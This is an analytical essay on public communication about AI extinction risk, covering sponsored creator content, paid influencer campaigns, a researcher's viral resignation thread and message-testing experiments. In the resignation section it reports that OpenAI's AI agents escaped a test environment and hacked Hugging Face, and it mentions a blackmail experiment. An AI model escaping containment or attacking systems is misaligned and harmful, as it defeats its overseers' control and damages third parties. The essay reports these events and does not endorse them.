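Green defended his paid work with ControlAI in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said he wanted to help viewers understand AI better by exposing them to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, whose guests included Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The interviews are good evidence that ControlAI hadn't bought Green's opinion, particularly since he leans towards thinking extinction unlikely. But people who watch only SciShow would not have seen them.

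The sponsorship still made the episode easier to criticize, because payment invites suspicion. One critic made a video that attacked the episode's comparison of AI development with the Manhattan Project and investigated its sponsor, ControlAI. The critic also repeated the distraction objection, accusing the episode of helping industry propaganda distract people from problems such as disinformation.

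In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder told her viewers that she had refused an offer to make paid content about AI risk. *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a physics blog, attributes the offer to effective altruists. It calls approaching her a bad idea, but says the same offer would have been perfectly reasonable for many other creators.

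Its argument separates people who teach from people who investigate. Foundations and government agencies have long paid for children's television, and nobody minds when a grant helps *Sesame Street* teach the alphabet. A journalist can't take a grant that assumes the answer, because readers want the journalist's own judgement. Hossenfelder's viewers follow her for her verdicts on scientific claims, and some pay her directly for them. SciShow mostly teaches, so on this view its sponsorship is easier to defend.

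The distinction is useful, but it makes AI risk sound more settled than it is. Nobody disputes the alphabet, so people don't worry about bias on *Sesame Street*. A grant to explain how reinforcement learning works would be similar, but a grant to explain that AI may kill everyone supports one side of a dispute among experts, even if the creator sincerely agrees and gets every fact right. As the blog says, it isn't always obvious which kind of YouTuber someone is, and a creator may teach in one video and give opinions in the next.

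A creator who takes such a grant should at least name the funder in the video, say whether the funder could change the script, and remain free to disagree. The Future of Life Institute advertises its accelerator publicly, and ControlAI discusses its sponsorships with reporters. This is better than secrecy, but most viewers will never read a nonprofit's website or a newspaper article about the funding.

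### Influencers on the other side

AI companies and their allies also pay creators. Some of this is ordinary advertising, such as the ChatGPT promotion covered in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*. Viewers understand the purpose of an app advertisement if it is labelled.

Paid campaigns about policy are more worrying. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns had run for over a year, apparently through the marketing company Urban Legend, and most of the posts didn't mention payment.

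One post was openly presented as an advertisement. It named Build American AI, which doesn't have to reveal its donors and has links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns were linked to a second such group, Innovation Council Action. In *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, Radauskas (2026) reported that the influencers had also shared posts against Anthropic.

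Model Republic has ties to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against misconduct by AI companies, so it isn't a neutral observer. It wrote only that the influencers had "likely" been paid. Sharing the same links is good evidence of coordination but doesn't prove that any particular person took money.

If the findings are right, these campaigns did worse than SciShow on the most basic requirement, disclosure, since SciShow's viewers could find out who the sponsor was. The campaigns also make it harder for the industry's allies to complain about paid messages, as David Sacks did when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. A paid argument for selling chips to China, or for the view that AI is dangerous, may still be a good one, but readers need to know about the money when they decide how far to trust the person making it.

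Ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reported on a sting in which 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. The offers weren't about AI, and the influencers who agreed might not have followed through. Still, a funder on either side of the AI debate who wanted to stay hidden could probably find willing creators easily.

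Open funding also harms honest speakers, because once people know that some participants in a debate are being funded, they start to suspect paid influence everywhere. When Jacob Coxon posted a resignation thread in September 2026, some people claimed that he had received public-relations help with it.

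## Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in a seven-post thread on X that he had left Anthropic. By the morning of 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Spartz's "murder" video had 10 million. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because people have to choose to watch a YouTube video, while X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen and may count the same person several times.

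Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable rather than safer.

### What Coxon wrote

In his first post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Most news reports quoted his claim in the third post that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

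In the fourth post, Coxon explains why these people keep building something they think could kill them. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first. Their reasoning is much like Grace's toy game with a 50% chance of disaster, where each player builds only because the other might, so a believable agreement would help them both.

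Coxon hoped that American labs would agree to slow down together, and he thought a recent attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had made such an agreement easier to reach. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the site. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he wrote might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the last post, he asked researchers at the labs to call for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

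According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to race, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work.

### Colleagues confirm it

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and worked on the blackmail study, replied 83 minutes after the third post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

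Other current employees of AI companies joined in. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction" (Fortune, 2026). Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less sure about literal extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

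The table gives views for single posts. The replies and their view counts come from Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), and the figures for the two earlier resignations come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

| Post | Views | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, first post | 169 million | 13 September 2026 |
| Coxon, third post ("kill us all") | 24.1 million | 10 September 2026 |
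| Hubinger's reply | 40.2 million | 10 September 2026 |
| Wang's reply | 2.0 million | 10 September 2026 |
| Wolfe's reply | 0.5 million | 10 September 2026 |
| Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | September 2026 |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million | 48 hours after posting |

Adding up the view counts would count many people more than once, but the counts do show that most people who saw the first post didn't read the rest of the thread. On 10 September the first post had over 150 million views, about six times as many as the third. More people saw the extinction claim in Hubinger's quote of it than in the thread itself. Coxon suggested a temporary ban three posts later, so probably only a small minority of viewers knew about the suggestion.

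The third post was unusually easy for colleagues to confirm because it was about their own beliefs, and Hubinger only had to report his. His reply is therefore strong evidence that senior people at Anthropic take the risk of extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence that they are right to do so.

It also doesn't confirm Coxon's date. "By the end of the decade" leaves a little over four years, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten. If his 10% were spread evenly, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as the systems improve. Coxon had written only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, which someone who puts the chance at 1% could accept. Stanciuc's report also made Hubinger sound more pessimistic than he was by replacing "not clearly on track" with "not on a path" to finding a plan.

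The replies don't show how many AI researchers agree with Coxon. Researchers who disagreed had less reason to post, particularly once a senior colleague had backed him. Wang's word "common" reflects her impression of her own circle.

### Television and the chief executive

Coxon explained himself to Anderson Cooper on CNN the following evening. He said that today's models didn't scare him as much as the idea of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent", which describes recursive self-improvement in words a general audience would understand. On the same day Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

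The television appearances came too late to explain most of the thread's reach. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the first post had over 115 million views on 9 September, about two thirds of the total four days later. Television did take the message to people who don't use X, and most American adults have no account there. The singer Sheryl Crow also urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

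In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic praised its own safeguards. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei shared Coxon's worries about self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

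To paddo, this meant that Amodei agreed about the danger but rejected the remedy, and that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Saying he rejected the remedy seems a little too strong, because Coxon had also welcomed pacing agreements between American labs, and the two men agreed on that part. They disagreed about whether the world might also need a ban, and about who should decide. Coxon didn't want a private company to make the choice, while Amodei, as paddo describes his essay, would let Anthropic set its own pace with outside evaluators watching.

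### Why this warning spread

More senior people had already given the same warning. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team seven months before Coxon resigned, wrote that "the world is in peril". Hinton had quit his job at Google. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

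All of these people were insiders, so being an insider can't be the whole explanation. According to paddo, the difference was that colleagues confirmed Coxon's account. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves reveal it once they see others doing so. Hendrycks hoped to start one with his list of signatures in 2023. The July letter counts against this explanation, since 1,100 employees had already spoken together and got much less attention. But the letter asked for policy tools, whereas Hubinger wrote in his own name that AI could kill everyone and gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

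Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was the public's mood. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was a few months old and most people found it astonishing. By September 2026, a large majority of Americans opposed new data centers, and governors of both parties had moved to restrict them. Garfinkle (2026) makes a similar argument in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*: the message was old, but people had finally become scared enough to believe it.

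The Hugging Face attack probably mattered too. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, points out that the attack gave people a real example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Sharma had no such example to point to in February. The blackmail experiment also fits this explanation, since it drew a large audience even though the crime took place only in a story.

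None of these explanations has to account for the full 28-fold difference between Coxon's and Leike's view counts, because reposts multiply small advantages. If 1,000 people see a post at first and every 100 views lead to 90 more through reposts, the post will end up with 10,000 views. If every 100 views lead to 99 more, it will end up with 100,000. A post that people are 10% more likely to repost can therefore get ten times as many views, and a lucky early repost by a large account could make up for a weaker message.

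Coxon's repost rate suggests that he reached well beyond people who already agreed with him. His first post got about one repost for every 1,000 views, while Sharma's got about five. Posts seen mostly by sympathetic followers usually have a higher repost rate than posts that X shows to strangers.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, an information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy everyone else. If each person's judgement of a warning is right two times in three, and the first two people both endorse it, a third who privately doubts it should still go along, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. A thousand endorsements then contain no more information than the first two, and when two such people agree, they are both wrong one time in five.

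This is a good reason not to treat 790,000 likes as 790,000 independent opinions. It applies less to the researchers who replied, since they were mostly describing what they already thought. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job".

### Where was the evidence?

Forlini complained that the thread was vague. Coxon hadn't published emails or screenshots, named a project that someone could stop, or described a moment when managers ignored a warning. She thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change. A friend of hers who covers the arts for a local news outlet asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, and the thread contained no advice for someone in that position. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

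The complaint about remedies is partly unfair, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban and had asked lab researchers to speak up. But neither suggestion gives an arts reporter much to do, and he had chosen an audience of people like her when he went on television. ControlAI's supporters, by contrast, could at least send an email.

Coxon may not have had the kind of documents Forlini wanted as evidence. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Axios called him a whistleblower, which usually means someone who reveals hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon was objecting to something the companies did openly.

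That makes the missing documents easier to excuse, but it creates a problem for his opening claim. A reader who is told that Anthropic isn't "acting responsibly" will probably assume that he had watched it do something reckless. If he had written that Anthropic hadn't yet cut corners but that the race would eventually force it to, his first post would have been less exciting but more accurate about what he had seen.

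The thread also does not explain how AI would kill people. Coxon later wrote on X that he needed to "work on" this, and that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's team, had presented a specific scenario, and critics had attacked its details.

### Four months at Anthropic

Critics also questioned how much Coxon could know about Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that Coxon had reportedly worked there for about six weeks, or at most a few months. Citing the Daily Caller, paddo gives a starting date in July. Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months. He also said that employees' shares vest (become theirs to keep) after six months, and that he left two months before his would have vested.

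Coxon wrote that he had spent "the last three years" at "both OpenAI and Anthropic". This is true, but readers who didn't know his history could easily assume he had been at Anthropic much longer than he had. His short time there matters most for his claims about the company's culture, but Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed much of what he wrote about it. His description of OpenAI drew on far more experience but got less public support from the people it described. Several OpenAI employees shared his concern about the pace, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", but that isn't the same as agreeing that many colleagues hadn't grasped the stakes.

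### Did Coxon have help?

The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. This looked to paddo like an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist agrees to hold a story until a set time. People often arrange one when they leave a company with something to say.

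The claim that Coxon had public-relations help comes from a post by the news outlet Pirate Wires, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a political forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Citing unnamed sources, the outlet said that DEY., a firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, had been booking Coxon's interviews. One source also said that interviews the firm had booked in advance for Nate Soares overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation.

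The newsletter Obsolete, written by a journalist with a forthcoming book on the AI industry, had dismissed earlier suggestions that a paid campaign was behind the thread's success. It argued that if a paid campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument about the thread's reach, because a publicist can get someone onto CNN but can't make strangers repost a message 164,000 times. A publicist also couldn't have made Hubinger agree with it.

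There is nothing improper about Coxon, a 27-year-old with no media experience, getting help with hundreds of interview requests. If Pirate Wires' sources are right, though, his denial was at best incomplete, and it would have been much better to mention the help at the start. He was asking people to trust his account of what executives say in private, so even a small false statement about his own arrangements would damage his credibility. Unnamed sources aren't enough to establish that he made one.

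### Is extinction a sales pitch?

Coxon wrote that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt" because he knew many people thought it was. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Companies would presumably conclude that a technology that powerful could also handle routine work such as invoicing.

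In Coxon's case, his resignation is good evidence against the crudest version of this objection, which is that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. Someone who wanted to profit from hype would have waited until November to leave, but he left two months early and gave up his Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

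Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise if investors became more excited about AI in general. But he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested that the world might need to ban improvements to its main product, which would be unlikely to raise its share price. He also became famous overnight, and the shares he lost don't rule out that he wanted attention.

Coxon's sacrifice proves nothing about the people who stayed. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's planned share sale made them rich. The question is fair, but giving up the shares wouldn't by itself make anyone safer, so keeping them doesn't prove that Thomas was lying. A better test would be whether employees spend the money on reducing the risk,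 or support rules that would make their shares worth less.

A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, depending on what investors and customers take from it. In an invented example, a warning persuades investors that an AI company will earn 10% more than they had expected if governments let it keep selling. It also raises their estimate of the chance of a ban from 5% to 15%. The company's expected earnings then fall slightly, from 95% to 93.5% (1.1 × 85%) of what investors had first expected it to earn without a ban. With a small enough increase in the chance of a ban, the warning would raise expected earnings. The example shows why vague talk of enormous power is better marketing than a call for a ban.

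By this standard, Coxon's thread was poor marketing. A company preparing to sell shares has little apparent reason to want its alignment lead to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products. Anthropic may still have gained some advantage over its competitors, because it has long presented itself as the cautious lab, and customers or officials who fear AI may prefer a company that admits the danger. Amodei's remark about agreeing with Coxon fits that image, and he made it without promising to stop anything.

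AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a political version of the charge. It points out that industry figures who backed a moratorium in 2023 didn't observe it, and argues that talk of future risks made present ones look small while European politicians were negotiating AI rules. This is partly the distraction objection again. The point about conduct is a good one, but it doesn't count against Coxon, who told people to stop racing and then left the industry.

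Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, may have made the best version of the objection. He told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi", but that the labs are tempted to use them because they help recruit "certain types of folks". This could be true even if everyone making the arguments believes them. By Coxon's own account, people at Anthropic keep building because they think the technology is dangerous and don't trust anyone else with it. Their work seems more important when the danger is more frightening. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had drawn people into the field also supports Guerrero-Saade's point.

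### What politicians did

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg notes that none of the earlier resignations had drawn such a quick response from both sides of politics.

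The thread deserves only limited credit for these political responses. As paddo points out, Sanders was already drafting his bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development before Coxon posted. He introduced it that month, but it hasn't become law. Cruz's remark didn't commit him to voting for anything.

Lichtenberg saw the two senators and "over 100 million accounts on X" as signs that the Overton window had opened. The number refers to views, not accounts, and many of those views must have come from people who scrolled past or thought Coxon was ridiculous. The senators are better evidence, because a politician who calls extinction a serious risk is betting that voters won't laugh at the idea the way people in the White House press room did in 2023.

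### What the polls can and can't show

Lichtenberg's polling evidence comes from the months before the thread, and the questions were about data centers.

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup | Views on data centers | An even three-way split became majority opposition | February and March 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether it is "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" | 64% said it wasn't | Shortly before the thread |
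| Reuters/Ipsos | Higher electricity rates | 77% worried | Shortly before the thread |
| Gallup and Economist/YouGov | A data center in the local area | 71% or more opposed | By September 2026 |

These results support the idea that Coxon had a receptive audience, but they can't show that he changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters asked their questions before he posted. They also reveal little about people's views on extinction. People may oppose a data center because of their electricity bills and still think the talk of killer AI is nonsense, or they may fear superintelligence and not mind having a data center nearby.

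To show that opinion changed after the thread, a poll would have to repeat an earlier question word for word, since people who say they are "worried about AI" may be thinking of their jobs. The change would also have to be fairly large. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a rise of three points could easily be chance.

Claims about political parties need even more caution. If two polls each include 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats, the margin of error for a change in the gap between the parties is nearly 10 points. A headline about a growing partisan divide over AI could therefore reflect only sampling error.

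Even a large, well-measured rise in fear would be hard to attribute to Coxon's thread. In the same week, Pachocki published an essay about his concerns for humanity, Amodei published his own, Hinton was on the BBC, and people were still talking about the Hugging Face attack. Comparing people who saw the thread with people who didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because X shows posts about AI mostly to people already interested in it. Researchers can isolate a message's effect only by choosing at random who sees it.

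## Experiments on which framings persuade

In a message test, researchers randomly assign who sees the message, so the groups are roughly alike in other ways, such as age and politics. The control group gets an unrelated text or nothing, and its answers show what the others would probably have said without the message.

Suppose 500 people read an article about extinction and 500 read one about gardening, then all of them rate their support for an AI treaty from 0 to 100. The extinction readers average 54 and the gardening readers 50. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much people's ratings vary, which researchers measure with the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical rating is from the average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. A random extinction reader would give a higher rating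 than a random gardening reader about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the articles had the same effect.

The margin of error in this example is about 2.5 points either way, so the article very probably had some effect. With 50 people per group, the margin would be nearly 8 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance. Comparing two framings is harder, because their effects usually differ less from each other than from the effect of no message. Measuring the difference between two articles' effects to within one point would take about 3,000 readers per article. Several tests of AI messages showed each message to 50 people or fewer.

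### Agreeing, ranking and acting

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a 2023 survey in which 59% of Americans agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was the belief that other problems mattered more.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction did, which is hardly more than the share among all voters. Persuading somebody that extinction is likely may therefore gain a campaigner very little politically.

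Few tests of AI-risk messages measure whether they lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) shows how researchers could do so. Participants in Britain had conversations on one of eight political issues, each linked to a real petition, and about a fifth were in a control group. A campaigner can learn more from counting signatures on a real petition than from asking people whether they would sign one.

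### The Seismic Foundation's case for jobs and children

The best-known argument against leading with extinction is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation and another at the campaign agency Blue State. They fear catastrophe themselves and openly want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. Because they want a message that works, they have a reason to judge the extinction message honestly, but they also have a reason to favour the strategy their organisation has chosen.

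Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. People reminded of death become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so they don't expect something that doubles every four months to grow 512-fold in three years. And people remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The evidence for these barriers comes from research on other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI.

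The paper's own data come from two surveys. In June 2025 Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Sixty per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The paper also mentions polls in which around 60% worry about losing control of AI, so these figures don't show that more people worry about jobs than about catastrophe.

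More of the evidence for emphasizing jobs comes from an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, which had the most consistent scores, and then those about weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk ranked lower. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

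This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. If a jobs message would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and an extinction message would get 9, a perfectly accurate panel would always rank the jobs message higher, and a campaigner might drop the extinction message even though it was nearly as good. The ranking would be the same if the numbers were 12 and zero. There was no control group, and nobody had to sign anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also drag down the whole theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health.

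Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a more awkward problem for Seismic's advice, because someone with these views could choose the jobs message every time and never write to a politician.

The advice to make the danger personal has been properly tested on other subjects. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an event such as a cyberattack on satellites. They compared it with an expert's story on the same subject, and with using the system to write about something irrelevant.

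| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

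Both risks felt closer to participants, by nearly the same amount, after they wrote about their own lives, but only satellite security gained much support. Seismic is probably right that people engage more with a danger they can picture in their own lives. Whether they then want a different policy seems to depend on the subject, so neither result can be used to predict the effect for AI.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

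Nate Soares has tested the opposite approach on a live audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end.

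About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They also said how confident they were and whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. The average probability estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

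| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) Newcomers plausibly change their views most because they have the most to learn, and Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the talk eye-opening might well decide they hadn't known much beforehand, which would make persuaded people look like newcomers. The experts' change of direction is based on two people.

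The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the risk of human extinction and was already far more worried than the public. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the talk's effect. The survey also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the mild social pressure of answering the same question again just after he had spoken. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, though the paper does describe most of these limits.

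### Articles, videos and short arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants more public awareness of extinction risks, used a similar design on people who hadn't volunteered to hear about AI. Its *Paper Summary* covers ten surveys from December 2022, each of which showed one news article or video to 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

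The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* repeated the exercise with seven items and 350 Americans in April 2023. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, which predicted everyone's death, raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. This counts slightly against the theory that people shut out reminders of death. The observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, since Fox News generally did poorly, but another *TIME* article raised the average by only about 4 points. Each item had only 50 readers, so chance may explain much of the ranking.

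In 2024, a group called AI Impacts ran a more revealing test, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the main round, each participant gave a p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a p(doom) again. Ten were arguments that AI threatens humanity, and the other was a dud, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The music argument, included as a control, was third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. So people are not very good at saying which messages move them, which Seismic's test relies on them to do. The result also shows why a control matters, since anyone who had tested only the music argument might have taken its high rating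 as a success.

In an earlier round, 21 people lowered their estimates after reading the arguments and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts attributed this to the counterarguments printed under each argument, because the direction reversed when it removed them. The Harvard event suggests that communicators don't have to hide objections to be persuasive. Kestin raised objections there and estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was able to reply.

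The argument from expert opinion did worst, which counts against a strategy built on famous signatories. A reader of the results offered a good explanation. The argument cited expert estimates of extinction risk such as 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. The experts' lower figures may have reassured some participants and led them to lower their own.

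Wilson's pilot study shows how such results can be misread. Wilson gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, one of four texts and asked whether it had made them more concerned. Seventy-nine per cent said yes, but some may have said so out of politeness, and the study had no control group to check for this. Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size of 0.228 as the impact of reading the material, but this statistic (Cohen's f) measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, not how reading them compares with reading nothing. Those differences could easily have been due to chance.

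Hou and colleagues had 97 people read warnings of severe dangers. Afterwards, the readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society, but the result for loss of control was inconclusive, and their views on who is responsible for harm hardly changed. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, which could be a drawback for campaigners who want mandatory safety tests.

People who already work in the field are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became very slightly more concerned after reading articles about safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

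The tone of a message may matter as much as its subject. In a controlled experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI raised people's sense of the risk most. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation most, partly because they made people think regulation would work, but fearful messages won more support for a six-month pause.

Very little is known about how long these effects last. The observatory, AI Impacts and the Harvard survey all questioned people in a single session. The observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but it didn't test whether its own did. If half of a 6.8-point rise lasts, 3.4 points remain, and a viewer who sees one video a year could forget most of it before the next.

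### How the framings compare

No experiment has compared all five framings (extinction, loss of control, misuse, jobs and distrust of companies) using the same people and the same outcome, so any ranking has to combine tests that measured different things.

Messages about extinction reliably raise people's estimates of how likely it is, but they do badly when people choose among messages. People don't seem to be put off by the whole subject, though. In Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, people preferred the name "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

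Warnings about loss of control seem to work better as stories. In Wilson's pilot, a story about people gradually losing control raised concern most and an abstract account of AI systems' goals raised it least, but each text had only about 25 readers, so this is weak evidence. People may find misuse easier to believe. In AI Impacts' test, arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, including people using catastrophic tools, did better than arguments about dangerous new machine agents.

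The differences between framings shrink when the question is about a concrete rule. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Seventy per cent wanted companies to be liable if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was therefore almost the same for child safety, misuse and loss of control. Only 43% wanted liability for bad help with homework, so people weren't just agreeing to everything.

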